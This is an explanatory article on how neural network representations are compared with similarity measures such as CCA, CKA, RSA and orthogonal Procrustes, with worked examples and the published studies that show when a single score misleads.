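# Why compare neural representations with several similarity measures instead of one score

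## What does it mean for two networks to represent inputs alike?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. Researchers compare activations across networks to find out whether two networks work alike inside. They have used these comparisons to track how a network changes during training, to see what extra width or depth does, and to check whether a small network trained to imitate a large one works the same way.

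In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 measures, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) distinguish representational similarity, which concerns the activations of intermediate layers, from functional similarity, which concerns outputs. Functional similarity is easier to measure because the outputs have the same meaning in both networks. The third output of an image classifier, for example, stands for the same class in both, so one can count the inputs on which the two predict different labels, or compare their accuracy or class probabilities. A more involved method, stitching, joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small connecting layer and checks how well the combined network performs. Hidden activations have no such fixed meaning, so the third unit of a hidden layer may respond to fur in one network and to nothing in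 particular in the other.

If two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that models with similar outputs may still use dissimilar representations, and that agreement on easy inputs may disappear on unfamiliar ones.

### From a layer to a matrix

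To describe a layer, a researcher runs N inputs through the network and records the activation of each of the layer's D units. This gives a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit. The same N inputs, in the same order, give a matrix Y for the second network, whose layer may have a different width. A similarity measure computes a score from X and Y.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents a unit as a column of the matrix X, which lists the unit's responses over the dataset, and a layer as the space that its units' columns span. Raghu and colleagues used a finite dataset because nobody can tabulate a unit's response to every possible input, and because they cared more about natural images than random data. X therefore describes the layer only on the chosen inputs.

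Convolutional networks, which process images, have layers that produce a grid of positions with several channels at each position. Comparing these layers also requires choosing whether to treat every channel at every position as a separate unit, or every position as a separate row with only the channels as columns. The second option preserves the spatial layout, but the two networks' grids must be the same size or the smaller one must be enlarged.

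The order of units within a layer is arbitrary, so subtracting Y from X entry by entry would not show whether two networks represent inputs alike. If we shuffle the units of a layer and shuffle the connecting weights to match, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. Two training runs from different random starting weights need not put the same feature in the same unit.

Finding the right order of units is not enough either. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe two earlier attempts to match units. Li and colleagues (2015) paired units across networks to maximize the correlations between partners. Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for groups of units in each network that linear mixtures of the other group could reproduce, and found only very small groups in intermediate layers. A toy experiment by Raghu and colleagues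 suggests why. They trained two small networks on the same regression task from different random starts. The most active units of the two networks looked unrelated, but well-chosen mixtures of units traced almost identical curves, apart from a flipped sign. The networks had much the same information but spread it differently over their units.

### Which differences to ignore

Every measure must therefore ignore some differences between X and Y. A change that doesn't affect the score is called an invariance of the measure. The four most important invariances run roughly from strict to permissive.

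A permutation reorders the columns of X. If a measure is invariant only to permutations, its score depends on what each individual unit responds to but not on how the units are numbered.

An orthogonal transformation replaces X by XQ, where QᵀQ is the identity matrix. It rotates or reflects the cloud of N points formed by the rows of X, and permutations are a special case. It preserves distances and angles between inputs but not the response profiles of individual units, so a measure with this invariance does not depend on the choice of axes.

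Uniform scaling multiplies every entry of X by the same positive number. This preserves angles and multiplies all distances by that number, so a similarity measure that is unaffected by uniform scaling does not depend on the overall size of the activations.

An invertible linear map replaces X by XA, where A is any matrix that has an inverse. This includes all the changes above and also allows stretching some directions more than others. Suppose a layer places two photographs of dogs 0.1 apart along one direction, and a photograph of a truck 10 away from the first dog along another. Stretching the first direction by a factor of 1,000 puts the dogs 100 apart, while the truck remains 10 away from the first dog. A measure that is unaffected by every invertible linear map scores the two arrangements as identical.

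Researchers often add invariances through preprocessing, sometimes without much notice. Centring subtracts each column's mean over the inputs, so a constant offset in a unit's activation no longer affects the comparison. Dividing the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) removes overall scale. Rescaling each row to length one also removes differences in how strongly each input drives the layer.

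Normalising representations before comparing them can help. In language models like BERT, a few dimensions have a far higher mean and variance than the rest and dominate any comparison of angles. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised every dimension, the similarities between words agreed better with human judgements. Klabunde and colleagues, who report this case, warn that normalising can do harm without this kind of knowledge about the representation.

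### Three measures and where they came from

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where the matching problem is worse than in machine learning: a brain scan records small volumes of tissue, and no list says which volume corresponds to which unit of a model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed to leave the activity patterns aside and compare tables of distances between them:

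$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{vec}(S_X),\ \mathrm{vec}(S_Y)\big)$$

Here S_X is the N × N table of distances between the rows of X, and vec lists the N(N−1)/2 entries below its diagonal. Two representations score high if the pairs of inputs that lie far apart in one also lie far apart in the other. For example, *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) used 96 stimuli, which makes 4,560 pairs, and defined the distance between two response patterns as 1 minus their Pearson correlation.

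RSA's invariances depend on the distance measure chosen. Rotation leaves Euclidean distances unchanged. Correlation distance is unaffected by scale, but rotation can change it because it subtracts each input's mean across units. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) reports that neuroimaging studies commonly compare the two tables of distances using Spearman correlation, which depends only on rank order.

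Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from 1936. It looks for the mixture of units in X and the mixture of units in Y that rise and fall together most closely over the inputs, then for the next best pair, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\ Yb_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\rho_i$$

Each new mixture must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network. D is the width of the narrower layer. CCA can use any linear mixture of a layer's activations, so applying an invertible linear map to either layer's activations doesn't change the score.

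Raghu and colleagues brought the method to deep networks in 2017 with a variant called SVCCA. SVCCA first drops the directions in which activations hardly vary, on the assumption that many of them are noise, and usually keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance. In one 512-unit layer, the top 25 SVCCA directions gave nearly the same accuracy as the full layer. A year later, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed PWCCA, which weights each correlation by how much its direction contributes to the original activations.

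Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) followed in 2019, when Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for comparing networks. With centred columns, its formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\ \lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared inner products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. It also equals the inner product of the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner products between inputs. So CKA, like RSA, measures how closely two tables of relations among inputs agree. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Statisticians have known this quantity as the RV coefficient since 1976.

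CKA is a close relative of CCA. Write u_i for the principal directions of X over the inputs and λ_i for the variance along each (up to a constant factor), with primes for Y. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\lambda'_j\langle u_i,u'_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}$$

If every λ is set to 1, CKA becomes the mean squared canonical correlation, up to a constant that depends on the widths. Unlike CCA, which weights all directions equally, CKA weights each one by the variance it carries.

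### The argument against CCA

Raghu and colleagues had reason to want such a permissive measure, because a layer's activations X usually go into a linear step that multiplies them by a weight matrix W. Replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product unchanged. A difference that the next layer can undo would seem not to affect how the network operates.

Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and X and Y both have rank N, meaning that no input's row is a linear combination of the other rows, then some invertible A turns X exactly into Y. We can construct A by adding D − N rows to X so that all D rows are linearly independent, which gives an invertible square matrix X′. Doing the same for Y gives Y′, and setting A = X′⁻¹Y′ gives XA = Y. A measure that is unaffected by any invertible linear map must therefore give X and Y the same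 score against any third representation. On 1,000 images, such a measure would not distinguish a trained layer of 4,096 units from a table of random numbers of the same size. This matters in practice because some convolutional layers have more units than the training set has images. Ignoring only rotations does not cause this problem, because rotations preserve the distances between inputs.

Their other objection would apply even with unlimited data. Gradient descent, the usual training method, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching a representation changes what a network goes on to learn. Networks from different random starts also develop similar large principal components. A measure unaffected by stretching gives the same score to two networks that match only in their directions of greatest variation and to two that match only in their directions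 of least variation. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that a measure should ignore only rotation, reflection and uniform scaling.

To test this, they trained ten networks of identical design from different random starts and asked, for each layer of one, which layer of another was most similar. The right answer is the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA identified it 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% for mean CCA, 10.6% for mean squared CCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. Guessing among nine layers would be right about 11% of the time. The theorem cannot fully explain CCA's poor results, because the test used the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and the widest layers had only about 16,000 units. CCA presumably did badly because it counts weak directions as heavily as strong ones. SVCCA, which drops the weakest directions, still reached only 15.1% at best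 with its recommended cut-off.

The gap did not appear in every kind of network. Kornblith and colleagues compared 12 sublayers of Transformers, the design behind modern language models, over 75,804 tokens of text, and all the measures did far better than chance. At one point of measurement, mean squared CCA identified 95.3% of sublayers and linear CKA identified 86.0%. At another, CKA identified 95.6% and CCA 87.8%. The case against CCA is strongest when layers are wide and there are few inputs.

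Ignoring rotation is also open to dispute. Many networks apply ReLU, a function that sets each unit's negative activations to zero, and rotating the activations before this step changes the output. Klabunde and colleagues report a result from Godfrey and colleagues that the invertible linear changes that have the same effect before a ReLU as after it are those that reorder units or rescale single units by positive factors. The argument for ignoring rotation therefore rests mainly on training. If the random starting weights favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of training paths.

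### Six families, and one number per pair of layers

RSA, CCA and CKA belong to a much larger stock. Klabunde and colleagues sort the representational measures into six families by what they compare.

| Family | What it compares | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | The best-correlated mixtures of units | CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA |
| Alignment | The activations themselves, after fitting one representation to the other | Orthogonal Procrustes, linear regression, unit matching |
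| Similarity matrices | Tables of relations between inputs | RSA, CKA |
| Neighbours | Which inputs lie closest to each input | Neighbourhood overlap |
| Topology | The shape of the cloud of points, such as its holes and separate pieces | Geometry score, representation topology divergence |
| Descriptive statistics | A property of each representation on its own | Intrinsic dimension, magnitude |

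Most of these measures produce a single number, and the early papers show how that became the custom. SVCCA returns a list of paired directions with a correlation for each. Raghu and colleagues wanted to compare every layer with every layer at many stages of training, so they chose to "condense these outputs into a single value" and drew the values as grids, with one cell per pair of layers. The grids made it easy to see that layers near the input broadly settle first. Kornblith and colleagues adopted this format and stated from the start that they wanted a scalar index.

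In a network eight times deeper than the basic design, CKA showed that more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. This matched the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each layer, which stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

They also made a finer comparison by taking each principal direction of one network's table of inner products and checking whether the other network's table scaled and turned it in the same way. Just before the output, the two networks shared only about ten directions, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. They preferred CKA for visualisation because this analysis "does not collapse the similarity to a single number", though they said it gave a more complete picture.

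## What can a single similarity score hide?

Two representations can differ in several ways. Some directions may shrink or disappear, a group of inputs may move away from the rest, or two networks may arrange the inputs in the same way using different features. A similarity score reduces all these differences to one number between 0 and 1, and different measures weight them very differently.

### Three scores for one pair of matrices

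Any centred representation X has a singular value decomposition, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are patterns over the inputs, and the columns of V are directions in the space of units. The singular values σ_i, on the diagonal of Σ, give the strength of each pattern. The variance along the i-th direction is proportional to σ_i².

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, consider the case where X and Y share their singular vectors and differ only in their singular values, σ_i for X and τ_i for Y. The matrix YᵀX then has singular values σ_iτ_i, and linear CKA reduces to

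$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2\tau_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}\ \sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^4}}$$

Orthogonal Procrustes has nothing to rotate here, because the directions already match. If we scale both matrices to Frobenius norm 1, the squared distance between them is 2 minus twice the overlap

$$\mathrm{overlap}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i\tau_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i\tau_i^2}}$$

CCA ignores stretching, so every pattern with a nonzero singular value in both matrices has a correlation of 1, however weak it is.

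Now let X have one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, and let Y have one of 10 and a hundred of 0.01. In X, the strong direction contributes half the variance (10² = 100) and the hundred weak ones contribute the other half (100 × 1² = 100). In Y, the weak directions contribute only 0.01 to a total variance of 100.01. All 101 correlations equal 1, so mean CCA is 1. CKA is (10,000 + 100 × 0.0001) / (√10,100 × √10,000.000001), or about 0.995. The overlap is (100 + 1) / (√200 × √100.01), or about 0.714.

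If we then set Y's small singular values to zero, only one of the 101 correlations remains, so mean CCA falls to 1/101. CKA barely changes, because its numerator drops by only 0.01 from 10,000.01. The overlap becomes 100 / (√200 × 10), or about 0.71.

| Y's hundred small singular values | Mean CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Y identical to X) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.714 |
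| 0 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 0.707 |

A later layer could undo the shrinking by multiplying the weak directions by 100, as long as noise did not obscure them, but setting them to zero destroys their information. Mean CCA changes only when the directions are set to zero, almost all of the change in the overlap happens when they shrink, and CKA hardly changes in either case. The mean CCA result also depends on which directions are averaged, since including only those that remain in Y would give 1 again.

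CKA behaves this way because it works with squared variances. X's strong direction contributes 10⁴ to the sum of σ_i⁴, and the hundred weak ones together contribute 100. The weak directions hold half of X's variance but account for about 1% of the sum.

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they replaced one principal component of a dataset with random noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original. The overlap falls by roughly the component's share of the total variance, while CKA falls by its share of the sum of squared variances. If one component carries 90% of the variance and another 10%, replacing the smaller one with noise lowers the overlap to about 0.90 but CKA only to about 0.99. Scores on five sets of recordings from monkey brains followed these predictions.

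### Moving some of the points

CKA can also fall almost to zero when most of a representation's structure is intact. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this for a simple change. Take a centred representation X, leave a share ρ of the inputs where they are, and move all the others by a distance c in one fixed direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the modified version approaches

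$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\mu_S\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{eff}}},\qquad D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here μ_S is the average of the rows that stay in place, and the mean in the denominator is over all rows of X. D_eff is an effective number of dimensions, which equals 1 if one direction carries all the variance and D if all directions carry the same amount.

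The limit arises because, once the two groups are far enough apart, the gap between them is much larger than every other distance in the modified representation. Its table of inner products then records little more than which group each input belongs to, so CKA measures how much of X's geometry follows that grouping.

Moving a single input far from the rest can bring the similarity score close to zero, even though the other inputs keep their positions relative to one another. After centring, moving one input away from the rest is equivalent to moving the rest away from it, so ρ is 1/N. Consider 10,000 inputs whose original representation has an effective dimension of 25, with an outlier whose original row had average length. As the outlier moves farther away, the score approaches 1/9,999 × 1 × 5, or about 0.0005.

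The change doesn't have to affect classification either. If a group of inputs moves parallel to the boundary that separates it from the others, the same linear classifier separates them with the same margin. The movement also has no effect on a later layer's output if that layer's weights are at right angles to it.

To test the theorem, Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions and another 10,000 from a similar cube whose centre was 1.1 away. As they moved the second cube in a random direction, CKA soon dropped below 0.2. CKA with a radial basis function kernel, which gives more weight to nearby points, also dropped unless the kernel was very narrow. Davari and colleagues count this as a failure because each cube keeps its internal arrangement and the two remain separate. That is debatable, because a measure of overall geometry should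 reflect the move. Two random points in the same cube are typically about 13 apart, so the cubes start out almost on top of each other and end up as distinct clouds.

Their test on a trained network is more convincing. They took the activations of a small convolutional network's last hidden layer for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and fitted a linear classifier that was about 91% accurate. Then they shifted the activations for one class in a direction that did not cross the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted versions fell to nearly 0, even though a single linear classifier still got more than 90% of the images right in both. Shifting only one image also lowered CKA drastically, but that image had to be moved much farther.

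High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10 with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The networks' early layers had high CKA scores, but their filters looked entirely different, and simple classifiers trained on those layers did not perform equally well.

### Redrawing a network's CKA map

Davari and colleagues also tested whether they could change a network's CKA map, the grid of CKA scores between its layers, while preserving its behaviour. They continued training a CIFAR-10 network with two penalties, one for changing the network's original outputs and one for each cell of the map that differed from a chosen target. Whenever accuracy on held-out images dropped too far, the procedure reduced the weight of the map penalty.

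The original network classified 85.9% of test images correctly. A version with high CKA between its first and last layers reached 85.4%, one with high CKA between all layers 85.5%, and one with low CKA between all layers 85.4%. Other target maps were drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. The resulting CKA maps closely resembled these drawings, and accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%. In larger networks, the patterns that earlier work had linked to width could also be removed. A double-width network took on the CKA map of a thin one, and its accuracy fell from 93.9% to 93.3%.

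The extra training moved a subset of the points on its own, as in the theorem. In the network with high CKA between all layers, a plot of the last hidden layer shows part of one class far from all the other points.

These networks did change internally, so the change in CKA was not an error. But the experiment shows that one cannot infer a network's level of performance from its CKA map, or the map from the performance. It provides less evidence about other kinds of behaviour, because the reported results cover accuracy on ordinary test images, not robustness or the pattern of errors.

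### Noise with a high score

Cloos and colleagues asked what a high similarity score guarantees. They started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to a set of brain recordings, stopping when the score was close to 1. As the score rose, they trained simple classifiers to read task variables from the synthetic data. In one of the five datasets, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to attend to either colour or motion, and the classifier had to identify which.

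On that dataset the CKA score approached 1, but the classifier never did as well on the synthetic data as on the real recordings. Plain linear regression, another common way to compare models with brains, had the same problem. The synthetic data reproduced the strongest principal components, but some of the task information was in weaker ones. When Cloos and colleagues optimised for Procrustes similarity instead, the synthetic data captured the weaker components at much lower scores. Replacing the recordings with random data that had the same variances gave nearly the same curves, so the spread of variance largely determines which components the synthetic data must capture to reach a given score.

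The threshold for a good score varied with both the measure and the dataset. On one dataset, the score at which most of the task information became readable ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For the angular version of Procrustes similarity, 0.5 could be a good score on that dataset, but on another a good score had to be above 0.8. The angular version also uses a different scale. It converts the overlap into an angle and rescales it, which turns the 0.71 of the worked example into 0.51. Judging either number also requires knowing the score for unrelated data of the same size.

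Cloos and colleagues then optimised two measures at once to see which combinations of scores were possible. On the one dataset they tested, a high Procrustes score meant that CKA was also high, but a high CKA score was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores. The worked example, with a CKA of 0.995 and an overlap of 0.71, is one such case. They caution that their results partly reflect the optimisation method.

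### One pixel and a near-perfect RSA score

In the cases so far, a closer look at the same activations would reveal the difference. The problem is more serious when two networks arrange the inputs similarly but respond to different features of those inputs. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) deliberately built such networks in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

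They trained one image classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. They trained other networks of the same design on pictures with a single coloured pixel added in one of ten positions, each identifying a class. These networks learned to use only the pixel, so they classified pictures perfectly when it was present and performed near chance when it was absent. In one version, classes that were close together in the normal network's representation also had pixels close together in the image. In two control versions, the distances between pixels were either unrelated or inversely related to the normal network's distances.

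On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the network with matching positions and the normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks. The control networks scored much lower. On pictures without the pixel, all the scores were low. Testing on different images would therefore have exposed the difference.

The same trick worked with brain data. Dujmović and colleagues added small patches to images that an earlier study had shown to macaques. They placed the patches to match the distances between responses recorded in inferior temporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied only on the patches matched the brain as well as one trained on natural images did. This matters because, as *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* notes, researchers often describe networks with high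 RSA scores as good models of biological vision, even though these networks fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision.

Real datasets are unlikely to contain pixels arranged to match a monkey's brain, so in a further experiment the pixels were placed according to the ordinary hierarchy of the categories instead of brain data: animate things near the bottom of the picture and inanimate things near the top, humans on one side and animals on the other, with faces and bodies grouped within each. The resulting network matched human brain responses as well as a normally trained network did, while random placement gave a significantly lower score. Any feature that follows the hierarchy could have the same effect, and many features plausibly follow it. For example, cats resemble dogs more than they resemble aeroplanes in colour and texture as well as in shape.

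### Does ordinary training produce such cases?

People don't normally train a network to produce a sword-shaped CKA map, and Davari and colleagues concede that some of the changes they studied may never occur in many applications. They worry most about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded pretrained models. They recommend using several measures and suggest orthogonal Procrustes, activation sparsity and visualisation as useful additions.

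Outliers can arise naturally in a network's representations. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, studied very deep or wide image classifiers whose CKA maps show large blocks of nearly identical layers. In these layers, one principal component carries most of the variance, and a small group of images produces it. These images have values along the component that are orders of magnitude larger than the median. They all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random starting weights.

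Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values removed the blocks in all three training runs tested, and in one run leaving out 1% was enough. The same few images therefore make layers within a network look alike and two networks look different. When Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty that kept any one component from dominating, the blocks disappeared and accuracy did not drop, so good performance does not depend on the blocks. But they mainly studied large networks trained on small datasets, and smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the effect.

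The uneven variance in the worked example seems to be more widespread. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two independent features of a string of zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. Yet *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before these networks' output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. Since CKA squares variances, a component with 5% of the variance counts a hundredth as much as one with 50%.

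The hard feature was no less important to the network's behavior. Changing the activations along that feature's direction flipped the network's answers about it without changing its other answers. But a network trained on both tasks had a high RSA score with networks trained only on the easy task and a low score with those trained only on the hard task. Networks trained on the same hard task did not look especially similar to one another.

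Part of this may be a real difference in method. Two networks can work out whether a sum is odd through different intermediate steps, which produce patterns of activation that no linear map converts into each other. A low RSA score between the two networks may therefore accurately reflect their different methods but still be a poor guide to whether they compute the same function.

The imbalance also appeared in transformers and convolutional networks, but not always in the same direction. In one experiment, image classifiers with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, favoured shape over colour even though colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training method and dropout, which randomly silences units during training, also slightly favoured the harder feature.

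Weak directions can matter in fully trained classifiers too. In the last layer, images of the same class often end up with almost the same representation, an effect called neural collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the small remaining variation contains fine-grained structure. Ding and colleagues found that CKA scores were slow to fall as weak components were removed from a trained language model's representations.

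*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) studies vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It compares one layer early in training with all 12 layers over 120 passes through the data. CKA captured the general trend, but it did not show the diverse paths that individual features followed. High similarity between layers may also come partly from the residual connections. However, tracking features is biased too. Researchers often extract features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild activations from a small number of active features. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this training also favours whatever carries the most variance.

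There is least evidence for the confounds that Dujmović and colleagues describe. They showed that features that follow the category hierarchy could produce the published matches between networks and brains, but not that such features actually produced them. Settling this would require finding the responsible feature in a real dataset. They know of no statistical method that completely removes such confounds when the stimuli are natural images and the features to control for aren't known in advance.

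## What does orthogonal Procrustes alignment measure?

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment measures the mismatch that remains between two representations after one is rotated or reflected to fit the other as closely as possible. It treats each representation as a cloud of points, one for each input, and does not allow stretching. Two representations count as identical if a rotation or reflection moves every point in one cloud onto the point for the same input in the other.

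The idea comes from the statistics of shape, where Kendall defined a shape in 1977 as what is left of a set of points after ignoring position, size and rotation. Williams, Kunz and colleagues used this work to build a family of distances between networks in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021). For networks it makes sense to ignore reflections too, because swapping two units is a reflection.

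### Finding the best rotation

Suppose X and Y have the same width and centred columns. We want the orthogonal matrix Q that makes the Frobenius norm of XQ − Y as small as possible. Schönemann found an exact solution in 1966. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}X^{\top}Y)$$

The first two terms do not depend on Q, because rotating X leaves its norm unchanged. So the best Q maximises the trace.

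Now take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has the singular values s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal. (These are not the U and V of X alone.) Reordering the factors inside the trace turns it into

$$\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}USV^{\top})=\mathrm{tr}(ZS)=\sum_i z_{ii}s_i,\qquad Z=V^{\top}Q^{\top}U$$

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal itself and none of its entries exceeds 1. The sum therefore cannot be larger than s₁ + s₂ + …, and it reaches that value when Z is the identity matrix, which means Q = UVᵀ. The sum of a matrix's singular values is its nuclear norm, written with a star, so the squared distance is

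$$d^2(X,Y)=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*$$

Rotating Y onto X requires the transpose, VUᵀ. The supplement to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* prints UVᵀ for this case in its lemma but gives VUᵀ in the proof, so code copied from the lemma would use the wrong matrix.

Dividing the nuclear norm by the product of the two Frobenius norms gives the overlap, a similarity between 0 and 1:

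$$\mathrm{overlap}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

When X and Y share their singular vectors, this reduces to the formula in the previous section. The squared overlap is the share of Y's variance that X reproduces after the best rotation and uniform rescaling.

### Four points in the plane

Let X have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and let Y have the rows (0, 2), (−1, 0), (0, −2) and (1, 0). Y is X after a quarter turn and a stretch by a factor of 2 along one axis. Multiplying out gives

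$$X^{\top}Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\-2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=UV^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are 4 and 2, so the nuclear norm is 6. Q is the quarter turn, which moves the second and fourth points of X exactly onto their partners but leaves the first at (0, 1) instead of (0, 2) and the third at (0, −1) instead of (0, −2). These two points are each off by 1, so the squared distance is 2, which matches the formula: 4 + 10 − 2 × 6 = 2.

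The overlap is 6/√40, or about 0.949. Its square is 0.9, so a rotation and a rescaling of X reproduce 90% of Y's variance. If we scale both matrices to Frobenius norm 1, the distance is √(2 − 2 × 0.949), or about 0.32. The numerator of linear CKA is 4² + 2² = 20 and the denominator is √8 × √68, so linear CKA is about 0.86. Mean CCA is 1, because an invertible linear map turns X into Y.

| Measure | Value | Value for identical shapes |
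|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.949 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance, both norms set to 1 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance, original sizes | 1.41 | 0 if the sizes also match |

The Procrustes overlap of 0.949 and the CKA of 0.86 can't be compared directly, because they are based on distances between different objects. The overlap equals 1 minus half the squared distance between the rotated, normalised representations, while CKA equals 1 minus half the squared distance between the two normalised tables of inner products. Equal scores therefore don't represent equal amounts of disagreement. Either score can be the higher one. In the previous section's example with 101 directions, CKA was 0.995 and the overlap was only 0.714.

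Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, worked out how far apart the two scores can be. If r_X and r_Y are the ranks of the centred matrices, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}}\ \le\ \mathrm{overlap}^2\ \le\ \min(r_X,r_Y)\cdot\mathrm{CKA}$$

At rank 1, this lets us calculate one score from the other. At rank 101, a CKA of 0.995 guarantees only that the squared overlap is at least 0.0099. In the random matrices that Harvey and colleagues sampled, the two scores could differ by a factor of two or three.

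CCA differs from Procrustes by whitening each representation, which rescales its directions so that all of them carry the same variance. Mean CCA is exactly the Procrustes overlap of the two whitened representations. In the example, whitening removes the stretch, the only difference that a rotation could not remove.

Procrustes alignment fits a rotation between units, but Harvey and colleagues showed that the resulting distance between X and Y can be computed from XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of inner products between inputs. It equals the Bures distance between those tables. It is therefore partly a matter of presentation that surveys class Procrustes as a measure that aligns units, and CKA and RSA as measures that compare tables of inputs. It also follows that the Procrustes distance, without normalisation, is zero exactly when all the Euclidean distances between inputs are the same in both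 representations.

### The angular version and the triangle inequality

A normalised representation is a point on a sphere, since its squared entries sum to 1. The angular version of Procrustes measures the angle between two such points after the best rotation:

$$\theta(X,Y)=\arccos\big(\mathrm{overlap}(X,Y)\big)$$

In the example, θ is 0.322 radians, or 18.4 degrees. This is close to the normalised distance of 0.320 because an arc and its chord have nearly the same length when the angle is small. The rescaled angular similarity from the previous section, 1 − 2θ/π, is 0.80 for this example. An overlap of 0 would give an angle of π/2 and a distance of √2.

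Both the angle and the distance satisfy the triangle inequality: the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to a third representation M plus the distance from M to Y. Suppose we rotate X to match M as closely as possible, then apply to both the rotation that best matches M to Y. The second rotation leaves the gap between X and M unchanged, so the mismatch between the rotated X and Y is no larger than the sum of the two distances. The best direct rotation from X to Y does at least as well. This argument relies on rotations preserving distances, so it fails for ordinary linear regression.

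Clustering can go wrong when the distance violates the triangle inequality. If two networks both lie close to a third, a clustering algorithm may put all three together, and the triangle inequality ensures that the first two are not far from each other. Using 1 minus the overlap as the distance violates this inequality. For example, if three representations are spaced 30 degrees apart along an arc, neighbours are 1 − cos 30° = 0.134 apart, but the outer two are 1 − cos 60° = 0.5 apart, more than the 0.268 that the triangle inequality allows.

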